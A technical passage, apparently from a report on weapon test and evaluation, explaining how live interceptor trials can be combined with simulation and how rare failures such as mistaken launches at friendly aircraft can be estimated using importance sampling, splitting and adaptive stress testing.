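Suppose testers fire 64 interceptors under randomly chosen conditions, and the average miss is 12 metres. They then simulate each shot under the same conditions, and the average simulated miss is 10 metres. Another 100,000 simulated shots, covering the whole mix of conditions, miss by 9 metres on average. Because the average for the 64 matched simulations is a metre higher, the live shots probably took place in slightly harder conditions than normal. Analysts can subtract that metre from the live average and estimate the true average miss at 11 metres.

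Statisticians call this method control variates:

estimate = live average − β × (average of the twins − average of the other simulated runs)

The weight β, which was 1 in the example, sets the size of the adjustment. With many simulated runs, its best value is the covariance of the live and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method from machine learning, starts instead from the simulated average, 9 metres, and adds the average difference between the live shots and their simulated twins, 2 metres, which again gives 11 metres. A tuned version also estimates β.

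Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate for n pairs and k further simulated runs:

variance = variance from live trials alone × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results. With unlimited simulated runs, each live trial is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones.

| Correlation ρ | Gain with unlimited runs | Gain with 64 pairs and 3,000 further runs |
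|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.99 | 50 times | 25 times |

If individual misses have a standard deviation of 10 metres, 64 live shots alone estimate the average miss to within about 2.5 metres. If simulated and live misses have a correlation of 0.9, adding the simulated results reduces that margin to about 1.1 metres, the same as 337 live shots alone would give. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when both simulated and live outcomes are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method using the same predictions can improve precision more in large samples.

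For the method to work, the live trials must be a random sample of the same mix of conditions as the simulated runs, or the analysts must correct for how they chose the trials. The simulator must stay fixed, and engineers cannot tune it on the pairs of live and simulated results later used to correct it. Analysts also have to estimate β from the few live trials they have, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between live and simulated results must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the common version of the method, which tunes β, helps at all. That threshold is 0.19 for 30 trials and 0.13 for 64. A decent missile model should exceed both values for miss distance.

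### Savings on robots and vehicles

Researchers have tried these estimators on real machines, with very uneven results.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, used recordings of real drives and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. When they estimated the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 further simulated runs gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. At the correlation they found, 0.995, the formula allows a gain of about 100, but the small number of extra runs limited the gain to about six. In their tests of a four-legged robot, the simulator's speed-tracking errors had almost no correlation with the real ones across 200 pairs. Using 50 of those pairs to train a correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 could no longer go into the estimate, and the variance fell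 by only about 6%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1, used 60 pairs, and counted how many live trials prediction-powered inference saved at 90% confidence.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Saving in live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
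| Car, closest distance at intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, speed tracking (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Arm, software trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, general software, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, general software, three starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |

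By the formula, a correlation of 0.72 should give a saving of about 50%. The arm tests saved less, probably because Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals, whose guarantee holds for small samples, and gave the simulator full weight instead of the best weight. In the test with four starting positions, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 simulated runs and was no greater at 50,000.

The last row of the table matters most for weapons. For that row, Badithela and colleagues dropped the starting position at which the robot did worst. The robot succeeded more often from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A simulator can look useful because it predicts which cases are obviously hard, and lose its value once the machine does well in nearly every case.

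*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to delicate handling tasks, with simulated scenes rebuilt from real ones. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that existing methods do not turn abundant simulation into proportional gains. They weight each live result by a bet based on a collection of simulators. They compared estimates from overlapping series of 30 trials, drawn from 119 real trials of a robotic arm moving a bucket. Most of their simulator collections beat the plain average in later rounds, but a deliberately biased one did not. Their method gives an estimate without a guaranteed upper bound, so it would not help a ministry that needs such a bound.

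### Why the gain disappears for rare failures

Average miss distance is a favourable case because every shot contributes information. A mistaken launch is a yes-or-no event that almost never happens. Suppose the real battery makes one mistaken launch in every 1,000 engagements. The simulator reproduces 90% of these, and it also shows a mistaken launch in 0.1% of the engagements where the real battery makes none. The two agree 99.9% of the time, yet by Chen and colleagues' formulas their correlation is only 0.65, and the gain is 1.7. Even a simulator that never showed a false mistaken launch would have to reproduce about 80% of the real ones to give a fivefold gain.

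Testers could not measure that correlation anyway. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, 64 live trials would produce no failures 94% of the time. When every live result is the same, the covariance between live and simulated results is zero, so the tuned estimator sets β to zero and the simulated results have no effect on the estimate. The analysts then have only the 4.6% bound from the live trials.

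The version with β fixed at 1 has a worse fault, which is that it can give a far too narrow interval. Say a million simulated engagements include 100 mistaken launches, and all 64 live trials and their twins succeed. The differences within the pairs are all zero, so the standard formula assigns no uncertainty to the simulator's error and puts the real failure rate between 0.008% and 0.012%. But 64 agreements are still consistent with a rate of up to 4.6% for the real battery failing while its twin succeeds. Badithela and colleagues similarly warn that some control-variate intervals can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. In their check, which used one simulator setting as "reality", this got worse as they added simulated runs.

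Testers can instead apply the method to a continuous quantity, such as how close each friendly aircraft's hostility score comes to the launch threshold. That would improve the estimate of the average score, but failures occur at the extreme scores. Luo and colleagues say their method covers averages, and they leave such extremes to other work.

### Modelling the simulator's error

Bayesian methods make room for what engineers already know about the simulator. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the standard approach in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form:

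live result = simulator's prediction + discrepancy + random variation

The discrepancy is the simulator's systematic error, and it can change with the conditions. Analysts start with a range of plausible discrepancies and narrow it with live results. If the simulator underestimates detection range by 3 kilometres in light rain and 5 in heavy rain, they can infer an error of about 4 in moderate rain. They usually model the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, which emulators also use. In conditions very different from those of any live trial, the inferred discrepancy reverts to what the analysts assumed at the start.

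Combining live and simulated trials works well for quantities that change smoothly and obey known physics. In *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, Werner (2023), then DOT&E's chief scientist, gives the example of a NASA wind tunnel where engineers test small models of aircraft, scale the results up with an airflow simulation, and keep correcting the simulation against new tunnel data.

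For a rare failure with few live trials, the starting assumption does most of the work. Suppose the simulated battery makes mistaken launches at a rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The analysts think the real rate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and that there is about a two-thirds chance it lies within some factor of the simulated rate. With a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the choice of factor leads to these 95% upper limits:

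| Real rate probably within a factor of | Upper limit before live trials | Upper limit after 64 clean live trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.5% |

All three rows use the same live trials, but their final limits differ by a factor of about 17. Under the most confident assumption, the live trials barely change the limit.

If the starting assumption allows only a few separate rates, a small change in it can greatly change the limit. Suppose the real rate is 0.01% unless the modellers have missed some mechanism, such as the hills, that raises it to 1%. Analysts who start with a 10% chance of such a mechanism still give it 5.6% after 64 clean trials, so their 95% limit is 1%. If they start at 5%, the chance falls to 2.7% and the limit is 0.01%. Few people could justify choosing 5% over 10%, yet that choice changes the limit a hundredfold.

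Werner describes a more cautious method from a missile study, which treats the statistical uncertainty in scarce live data as systematic uncertainty in the simulation. For mistaken launches, this would mean allowing for any simulator error consistent with the 64 trials, so the simulation would not reduce the uncertainty.

### Discounting simulated runs

Another approach counts each simulated run as a fraction of a live trial. In what statisticians call a power prior, analysts choose a discount a between 0 and 1, so that 3,000 simulated runs carry the weight of 3,000 × a live trials. If the battery completes all 3,000 runs and 64 live trials without a mistaken launch, the zero-failure formula gives:

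| Discount a | Equivalent live trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.01 | 94 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 364 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3,064 | 0.1% |

DOT&E has funded research on similar ways of pooling evidence. Freeman and Kerr (2023) report in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* that their team developed Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results. These methods are attractive because programmes collect a great deal of data that a strict operational evaluation would set aside.

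Choosing a is difficult. A refinement, the normalised power prior, treats a as unknown and estimates it partly from how well the two sets of data agree. This is sensible when both sets contain failures. When neither does, the 64 clean trials are about three times as probable with a = 1 as with a = 0.01, so the method tends to give the simulator nearly full credit. But this agreement doesn't show that the simulator would reproduce a real mistaken launch. It would be better to base the discount on the record of similar simulators on earlier weapons, particularly how often they missed failures that live use later revealed.

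### Conservative Bayesian inference

The methods above require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail, but they may be able to defend one statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

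Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes it, the method takes every prior consistent with the evidence, updates each with the test results, and reports the worst answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method. The earlier calculation from 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was an example.

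For the interceptor, suppose the accredited simulation, component tests and code analysis together justify some confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The worst prior places all of that confidence at exactly 0.1%, and all the remaining doubt just above whatever limit the analysts want to claim. After 64 clean live trials, the 95% limits are:

| Initial confidence that the rate is below 0.1% | Upper limit after 64 clean live trials |
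|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 0.1% |

At an initial confidence of 50%, the simulation adds almost nothing to the live trials. At 90%, it cuts the limit by a factor of more than three, a real benefit but a much smaller one than the million-run figures suggest. At 95%, the initial confidence already meets the target without the live trials. The calculation prevents analysts from gaining precision by choosing a conveniently shaped curve, but they still have to justify the initial confidence in the left column.

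*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, such as several engagements in one raid. But the method cannot make up for poor records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that when logs count a classifier's failures without recording their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the data conservatively. A battery's log should therefore distinguish a launch at a friendly aircraft from a failure to engage an enemy one.

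### Choosing where to hold live trials

Simulation can also improve live testing even if no simulated runs count toward the estimate. Testers search thousands of simulated engagements for the conditions where the battery comes closest to a mistaken launch, then run their live trials under those conditions. If the simulator is wrong about a condition, they waste a live trial but do not count a false success.

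Research on combining live and simulated trials is promising for finding faults. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses simulated runs to choose scarce tests of the target system. It balances scenarios that look dangerous against regions that earlier tests have covered poorly, because a scenario that looks safe in simulation may still fail on the real system. *SimFusion* (2026) switches between a fast, crude driving simulator and a slow, detailed one, and found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed one alone. That comparison was entirely in simulation, so it does not show how many of the failures would occur in a real car.

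Estimating a failure rate from deliberately chosen trials is riskier. Analysts can weight each result to correct for its chance of selection, but the correction can go badly wrong when failures are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraudulent transactions among 142,404 credit card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent, by checking 2.5% of the payments (about 3,560). When a model's predictions guided the choice of payments, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 92% for uniform random choice. One likely cause is that the model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods seldom picked them, even though those methods reserved half of their selection probability for uniform choice.

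A weapon programme can avoid the weighting problem by dividing the conditions of use into classes and bounding the failure rate in each one separately. Suppose simulation identifies a hard class, such as raids in heavy rain with friendly aircraft nearby, that makes up 10% of expected use. Testers run all 64 live trials under conditions drawn at random from that class and see no mistaken launches. The upper bound on the failure rate in the class is then 4.6%, so the class contributes at most 0.1 × 4.6%, or 0.46%, to the overall rate.

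That is ten times lower than the bound from 64 trials spread over all conditions, but it covers only a tenth of use. For the other 90%, the estimate depends on the simulator. If the weapon's failure rate there is below 0.1%, as simulated runs might indicate, the total is at most 0.55%. But the simulator also labelled those engagements easy, and if it omits an effect that causes a mistaken launch in 1% of them, they alone contribute 0.9%, about twice the bound on the hard class's contribution.

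Moving ten of the 64 trials to randomly chosen easy conditions would give some protection against faults there, while raising the limit on the hard class's contribution only from 0.46% to 0.54%. The ten trials would have a 65% chance of exposing a fault that affects one easy engagement in ten, but would probably miss one that affects one in a hundred.

Ordinary operations could supply much more evidence about the easy class. For systems too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) suggests fielding the least risky functions first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. A battery whose crew makes every launch decision could log whether its software would have fired at each friendly aircraft that passed. Ten thousand independent passes with no decision to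 fire would put an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of such decisions in ordinary peacetime traffic, using the real radar and real aircraft. Repeated flights by the same aircraft along the same route would add much less evidence.

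## Finding and counting rare failures inside a simulation

Most ways of combining live and simulated trials require a good estimate of the simulated battery's failure rate. If the simulated battery launches at a friendly aircraft once in 100 engagements, a few thousand runs are enough to estimate the rate well. If it does so once in 100,000, nearly every run ends without a failure, and analysts need methods that steer the simulation towards failures. These methods reduce sampling error but not validation error.

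### The cost of plain random simulation

In plain random simulation, or crude Monte Carlo, the computer draws each engagement at random from the assumed conditions of use, and analysts count the failures. If the failure probability is p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error ε, which is about 1/√(pn) when p is small. The number of runs needed is therefore:

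n ≈ 1/(pε²)

With simple random sampling, estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes ten million runs, about 100 of which would end in failure. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

A simple model can complete ten million runs in an afternoon. But if the battery's software behaves realistically only at its normal speed, and each engagement lasts a minute, the same runs would take 19 years on one computer or a week on 1,000, and the team might have to repeat them after every software change. Completing 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show that the simulated failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, but a battery is likely to do that only if it fails much less often than that.

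### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, analysts simulate dangerous conditions more often than they would occur, then adjust the failure count to correct for this. Suppose heavy rain affects 1% of engagements, and the simulated battery makes a mistaken launch in one rainy engagement in 1,000 and never in dry weather. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If analysts put rain in half the runs, rain is 50 times as common as in reality, so they count each failure in rain as a fiftieth of a failure. They can then expect 100 failures in 200,000 runs instead of ten million.

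In general, let f(x) be the probability density of conditions x in the assumed use, and let I(x) be 1 if the battery fails under those conditions and 0 if it does not. The analysts draw conditions from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal distribution. Then:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) × f(x)/q(x) over conditions drawn from q. The analysts therefore give each failure a weight of f(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some chance to every condition that can cause a failure. An ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their natural probability, and a single run would then give the exact answer, but constructing that proposal requires already knowing p.

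The gain can be large when engineers know where failures lie. Suppose one random disturbance, such as an error in a radar measurement, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the battery fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.265. That happens once in 100,000 engagements (p = 10⁻⁵). The analysts choose a proposal distribution with the same bell curve centred on 4.265, so half the runs fail. A failure at disturbance x has weight e^(−4.265x + 4.265²/2), so a failure at the threshold counts as about 1/8,900 of a failure and one a standard deviation further out as about 1/630,000. The variance of a single weighted result, divided by p², is about 4.8, compared with 100,000 for plain simulation. About 500 runs therefore give a relative error of 10%.

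### How a poor proposal can miss a failure mode

Suppose the battery also fails when the disturbance falls below −3.7, but the analysts don't know this. The true failure probability is then about 12 in 100,000. The proposal centred on 4.265 produces a value below −3.7 only about once in 10¹⁵ runs, so the 500 runs will contain only failures above 4.265. The analysts will report a rate of 1 in 100,000, a twelfth of the true rate, with an error of 10%. With 5,000 runs they would report the same wrong rate with an error of 3%. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because a run below −3.7, which almost never happens, would carry a weight of more than 60 billion.

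*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". Arief, Huang and colleagues proved a version of it for bell-curve disturbances in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). As failures become rarer, the true relative error of such an estimate grows exponentially, while the error analysts calculate from their own runs probably stays modest.

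One precaution is to draw some of the runs from the natural distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the natural conditions. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so a surprise failure cannot ruin the estimate. Because the weights have a ceiling, the researchers can also derive an upper bound that holds even if they have misjudged where the failures are:

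upper bound = weighted average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of runs, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence.

The bound takes many more runs than the estimate. With 500 runs, half of them natural, the last term of the bound alone is 3.4% at 95% confidence. Reducing that term to 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.7 million runs, while plain simulation needs 300,000 failure-free runs for the same bound. The 250 natural runs also have less than a 3% chance of reaching the second failure mode in the example. Any method that allows for unsuspected failure regions needs a similarly large number of runs, because only the natural runs can be relied on to reach those regions.

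The method does better when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues ran a million simulations of a small quadcopter that had to stay within a band of heights. At 99.9999% confidence, their bound on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the standard method and a reference estimate of 1.37% from 100 million runs. Their model of the failure region missed some failures, but the natural runs could still reach them.

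Arief and colleagues reduce the computation needed by assuming that any condition more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. A neural network can then learn a region that contains all the failures, and importance sampling uses that region to give an upper bound on the failure probability. In a simulation of one car following another, they calculate that 1,000 runs would estimate such a bound to within about 1%, taking about 400 seconds instead of the 3.7 months needed for plain simulation. The assumption is reasonable for braking distances but doubtful for the interceptor's classifier. For example, moderate jamming might cause a mistaken launch, while heavy jamming makes the battery lose the track and not fire.

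### The cross-entropy method

Engineers seldom know in advance where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method finds a centre in stages, using a measure of how close each run came to failure. For the interceptor, this measure could be the highest hostility score that the software gave to any friendly aircraft.

1. Choose an adjustable family of proposals, such as bell curves with a movable centre, and start with the natural distribution.
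2. Simulate a batch of engagements and rank them by score.
3. Take the worst 10% and use the lowest score among them as a temporary failure threshold.
4. Fit a new proposal to those runs, using their weights to correct for the current proposal.
5. Repeat with the new proposal until the temporary threshold reaches the real one.
6. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the weighted failure rate.

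The fitting step minimises a measure of the difference between the proposal and the natural distribution of failures, called cross-entropy.

In the bell-curve example with a single failure region, the worst tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28, and the new proposal is centred at about 1.76. The worst tenth of the second batch lies above 3.04, which moves the centre to 3.32. More than a tenth of the third batch passes the real threshold of 4.265, and the final centre is about 4.48. With 1,000 runs per batch, the search takes 3,000 runs, and the final estimate takes roughly 500 more.

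The choice of distribution family matters because a single bell curve cannot cover two distant failure regions well. It usually ends up covering the region that produced more of the early high scores. A family made up of several bell curves is more flexible, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that the estimate can still become unstable when failures fall into separate regions.

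### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Engineers who study the reliability of structures use a version called subset simulation. If F₁ to F₅ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, and F₅ is the failure itself, then:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × P(F₄ given F₃) × P(F₅ given F₄)

Five factors of 10% multiply to 1 in 100,000. In the bell-curve example, the corresponding thresholds are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.265.

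The analysts simulate a batch of engagements, keep the 10% that came closest to failure, and use these to produce a new batch. For a raid that unfolds over time, they can copy the state of each kept run at the moment it crossed the threshold for that 10%, then continue every copy with new random numbers. When conditions are fixed at the start, they can make small random changes to the conditions in the kept runs, using a rule that preserves the natural distribution, and reject any change that drops a run back below the threshold. They repeat this until enough runs end in failure, then multiply the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the probability of failure.

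If all runs were independent, five batches of 4,500 runs (22,500 in total) would give a relative error of 10%. More runs are needed in practice because runs descended from the same survivor resemble one another. Splitting still needs far fewer runs than plain simulation, and the analysts don't have to design a proposal distribution.

These methods need a score that rises gradually as an engagement approaches failure. Suppose the simulation includes the hills that garble identification signals, and a garbled signal switches a friendly aircraft's classification from "harmless" to "hostile" in one step. Until that switch, being near the hills doesn't raise an engagement's score. The early selections would then favour engagements that score high for other reasons, and could discard nearly all those near the hills.

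Arief and colleagues tested both methods on a two-variable problem with two failure regions, where they could calculate the failure probability accurately. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, usually with a reported error under 5%. Splitting underestimated it by 30–40%. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but the researchers already knew there were two regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for problems with several failure regions. For a weapon, it would be sensible to run more than one method from different starting points and investigate any disagreement, though agreement would not prove that every region had been found.

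### Adaptive stress testing and aircraft collisions

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. ACAS X was due to replace an older system, TCAS. Both were so safe that random simulation seldom produced a near-collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

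The method treats the search as a game. At each time step, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the aircraft, and the simulation moves forward. The program tries to maximise the total of these rewards:

- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
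- If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The penalty guides the program towards near-collisions before it has found one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the program can cause a near-collision, it gets a higher reward for finding a more likely way to cause one. Without that part of the reward, it might return absurd cases, such as a pilot who dives at another aircraft for no reason.

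The aviation authority had supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the researchers could not see its internal state. They therefore let the search program choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search program could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. The same technique would suit an interceptor whose manufacturer refuses to release its source code.

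Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. In some of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first warning. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near-collisions. A search of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25 near-collisions, including cases where conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate. The developers knew of this fault and were working on it.

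The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters that only one of them handled badly. Among 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions, 28 led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search, for near-collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X, found 39. After a software update, interceptor engineers could use this approach to look for raids in which the new version launches at a friendly aircraft and the old one does not.

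Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not by itself estimate their probability. The 18 near-collisions in 100 searches do not mean an 18% failure rate, because the program chose disturbances to cause them and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. The probability of the most likely path to failure does not give the overall failure probability either. Suppose one fault has a single path to failure with a probability of 1 in a million, and another has 1,000 separate paths with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The search would probably report the single path, although the other fault is 100 times more likely to cause a failure.

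*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate tasks. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches tend to converge on one failure and miss others. But the failures they find can help with estimation. If stress testing turns up three kinds of mistaken launch, analysts can build a proposal distribution that covers all three, then use importance sampling to estimate their combined rate.

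Estimates of ACAS X's near-collision rate came from very large random simulations, one with 75 million encounters. Flight tests supplied other evidence. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developmental flights covered only a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft could stay safely apart, while an operational evaluation of the airliner version took nine months of flying across the United States.

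Researchers are still extending these searches. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ship systems whose internal workings are hidden from the tester. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a fast model to predict where decision-making software will fail, then corrects the model as test results arrive. This method found failures more efficiently than the methods it was compared with, but its performance depends on how good the fast model is at the start.

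### Accelerated driving tests

Driving researchers have used importance sampling to estimate crash rates in long, complicated simulations. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step, so it can vary widely when there are many steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the product is about seven times its mean. With only two such steps, it is about 29% of the mean. Altering as few steps as possible limits this variation.

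In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues made most simulated vehicles behave like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, one nearby vehicle sampled its next manoeuvre from a distribution weighted towards dangerous ones. The researchers altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to intervene, using only data from the critical moments. They also tested a real car on two tracks while it responded to virtual traffic.

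The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimated crash rate.

| Tested car | Natural traffic | Accelerated test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, conventional driving model (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| Simulated, driving model trained by reinforcement learning (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
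| Simulated, two-lane highway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These results depend on the weights. In the 2023 highway simulation, 0.32% of accelerated tests ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.6 in 10 million. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their stated precision. One way of training the neural network produced a test that underestimated the crash rate. The researchers could detect this because they also had 234 million simulated runs in natural traffic. A weapon programme that adopted these methods to avoid such a large simulation would not have this check, although it could do a similar one on a simplified version of the battery.

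The real-car results are the most interesting for weapon testers because some programmes could run 156 tests. Testers could feed the interceptor's real computers and software simulated tracks that a program had chosen to be dangerous, and analysts could weight any mistaken launches. But, as in other mixed live and simulated tests, the real sensors never detect the virtual objects. With so few tests, the reported precision also depends heavily on whether the proposal covers every important kind of crash.

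The crash rates apply only to the traffic the researchers modelled. The 2021 simulation drew on driving databases, one covering 34.9 million miles, and used only daytime highway driving on dry roads. No ministry has a comparable record of friendly aircraft and enemy drones in the same airspace during a raid.

### Sensitivity to the assumed tails

Every method in this section takes the natural distribution f(x) as given. For rare failures, the part that matters is its tail, the extreme values that seldom occur and that engineers have seldom measured. In the bell-curve example, suppose the true standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1. The failure threshold is then only 3.88 true standard deviations from the centre, and the failure probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 5.3 in 100,000. The same 10% error in the spread matters much less for common failures:

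| Failure probability in the simulation | True probability if the spread is 10% larger | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 in 100,000 | 5.3 times |
| 1 in 10 million | 11 in 10 million | 11 times |

A few dozen measurements cannot determine the standard deviation to within 10%. With 64 measurements from live trials, the 95% upper bound on the true standard deviation is about 17% above the measured one. If the measured standard deviation is 1, analysts may calculate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a sampling error of 10%, but the true probability could be as high as 14 in 100,000.

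That calculation also assumes that the disturbance still follows a bell curve more than three standard deviations from the centre, where 64 measurements will probably include no values. Disturbances with occasional large glitches have a heavier tail. If the disturbance has the same average and standard deviation but follows a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for such data, the failure probability is 0.19%, or 190 times as high, even though the two distributions can look much alike in a sample of 64.

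Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied failures that occur when the sum of several random inputs exceeds a limit. They started with a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, then recalculated it after removing the most extreme 0.1% of each input's upper tail. With bell-curve inputs, the probability changed little, because failures usually occur when many inputs are moderately high together. With the heaviest-tailed inputs, nearly all of the probability disappeared, because a single huge value usually causes the failure.

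The amount of data needed differs just as sharply between light and heavy tails. In a test with ten inputs and the same failure probability, 1,000 measurements gave usable estimates for light tails. For heavy tails, estimates from 100,000 measurements were still far too low, and a million measurements were barely enough. Common methods for fitting a tail helped somewhat but introduced their own errors. Huang and colleagues recommend checking for heavy tails first and, where they appear, collecting many more measurements than 1/p.

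Analysts can at least show how much their answer depends on the tail. With importance sampling, they can reweight the same 500 runs for a standard deviation of 1.1, or for a moderately heavier tail, without running new simulations. Reporting the failure rate under several plausible tails would be more honest than reporting a single rate with a 10% sampling error. The choice of encounters has an equally large effect on ACAS X. In aviation authority figures reproduced by Lee and colleagues, the same version of the software had a near-collision rate of 0.017% in one set of simulated encounters and 1.9% in another.

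The tails of some distributions are practical to measure. Engineers can record a radar receiver's noise 100,000 times on a bench, and they can use years of air traffic data to measure how sharply friendly aircraft turn in peacetime. They cannot collect comparable data on the raids the battery will face in war, because an opponent will choose the timing, size and tactics.

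## Combat conditions that cannot be reproduced in peacetime

Live trials cannot reproduce some wartime conditions, however much money and range time a programme has. Testers can still collect evidence about parts of such a condition. The value of that evidence depends on why testers cannot stage the whole condition and on whether its parts affect one another.

### Why testers cannot stage them

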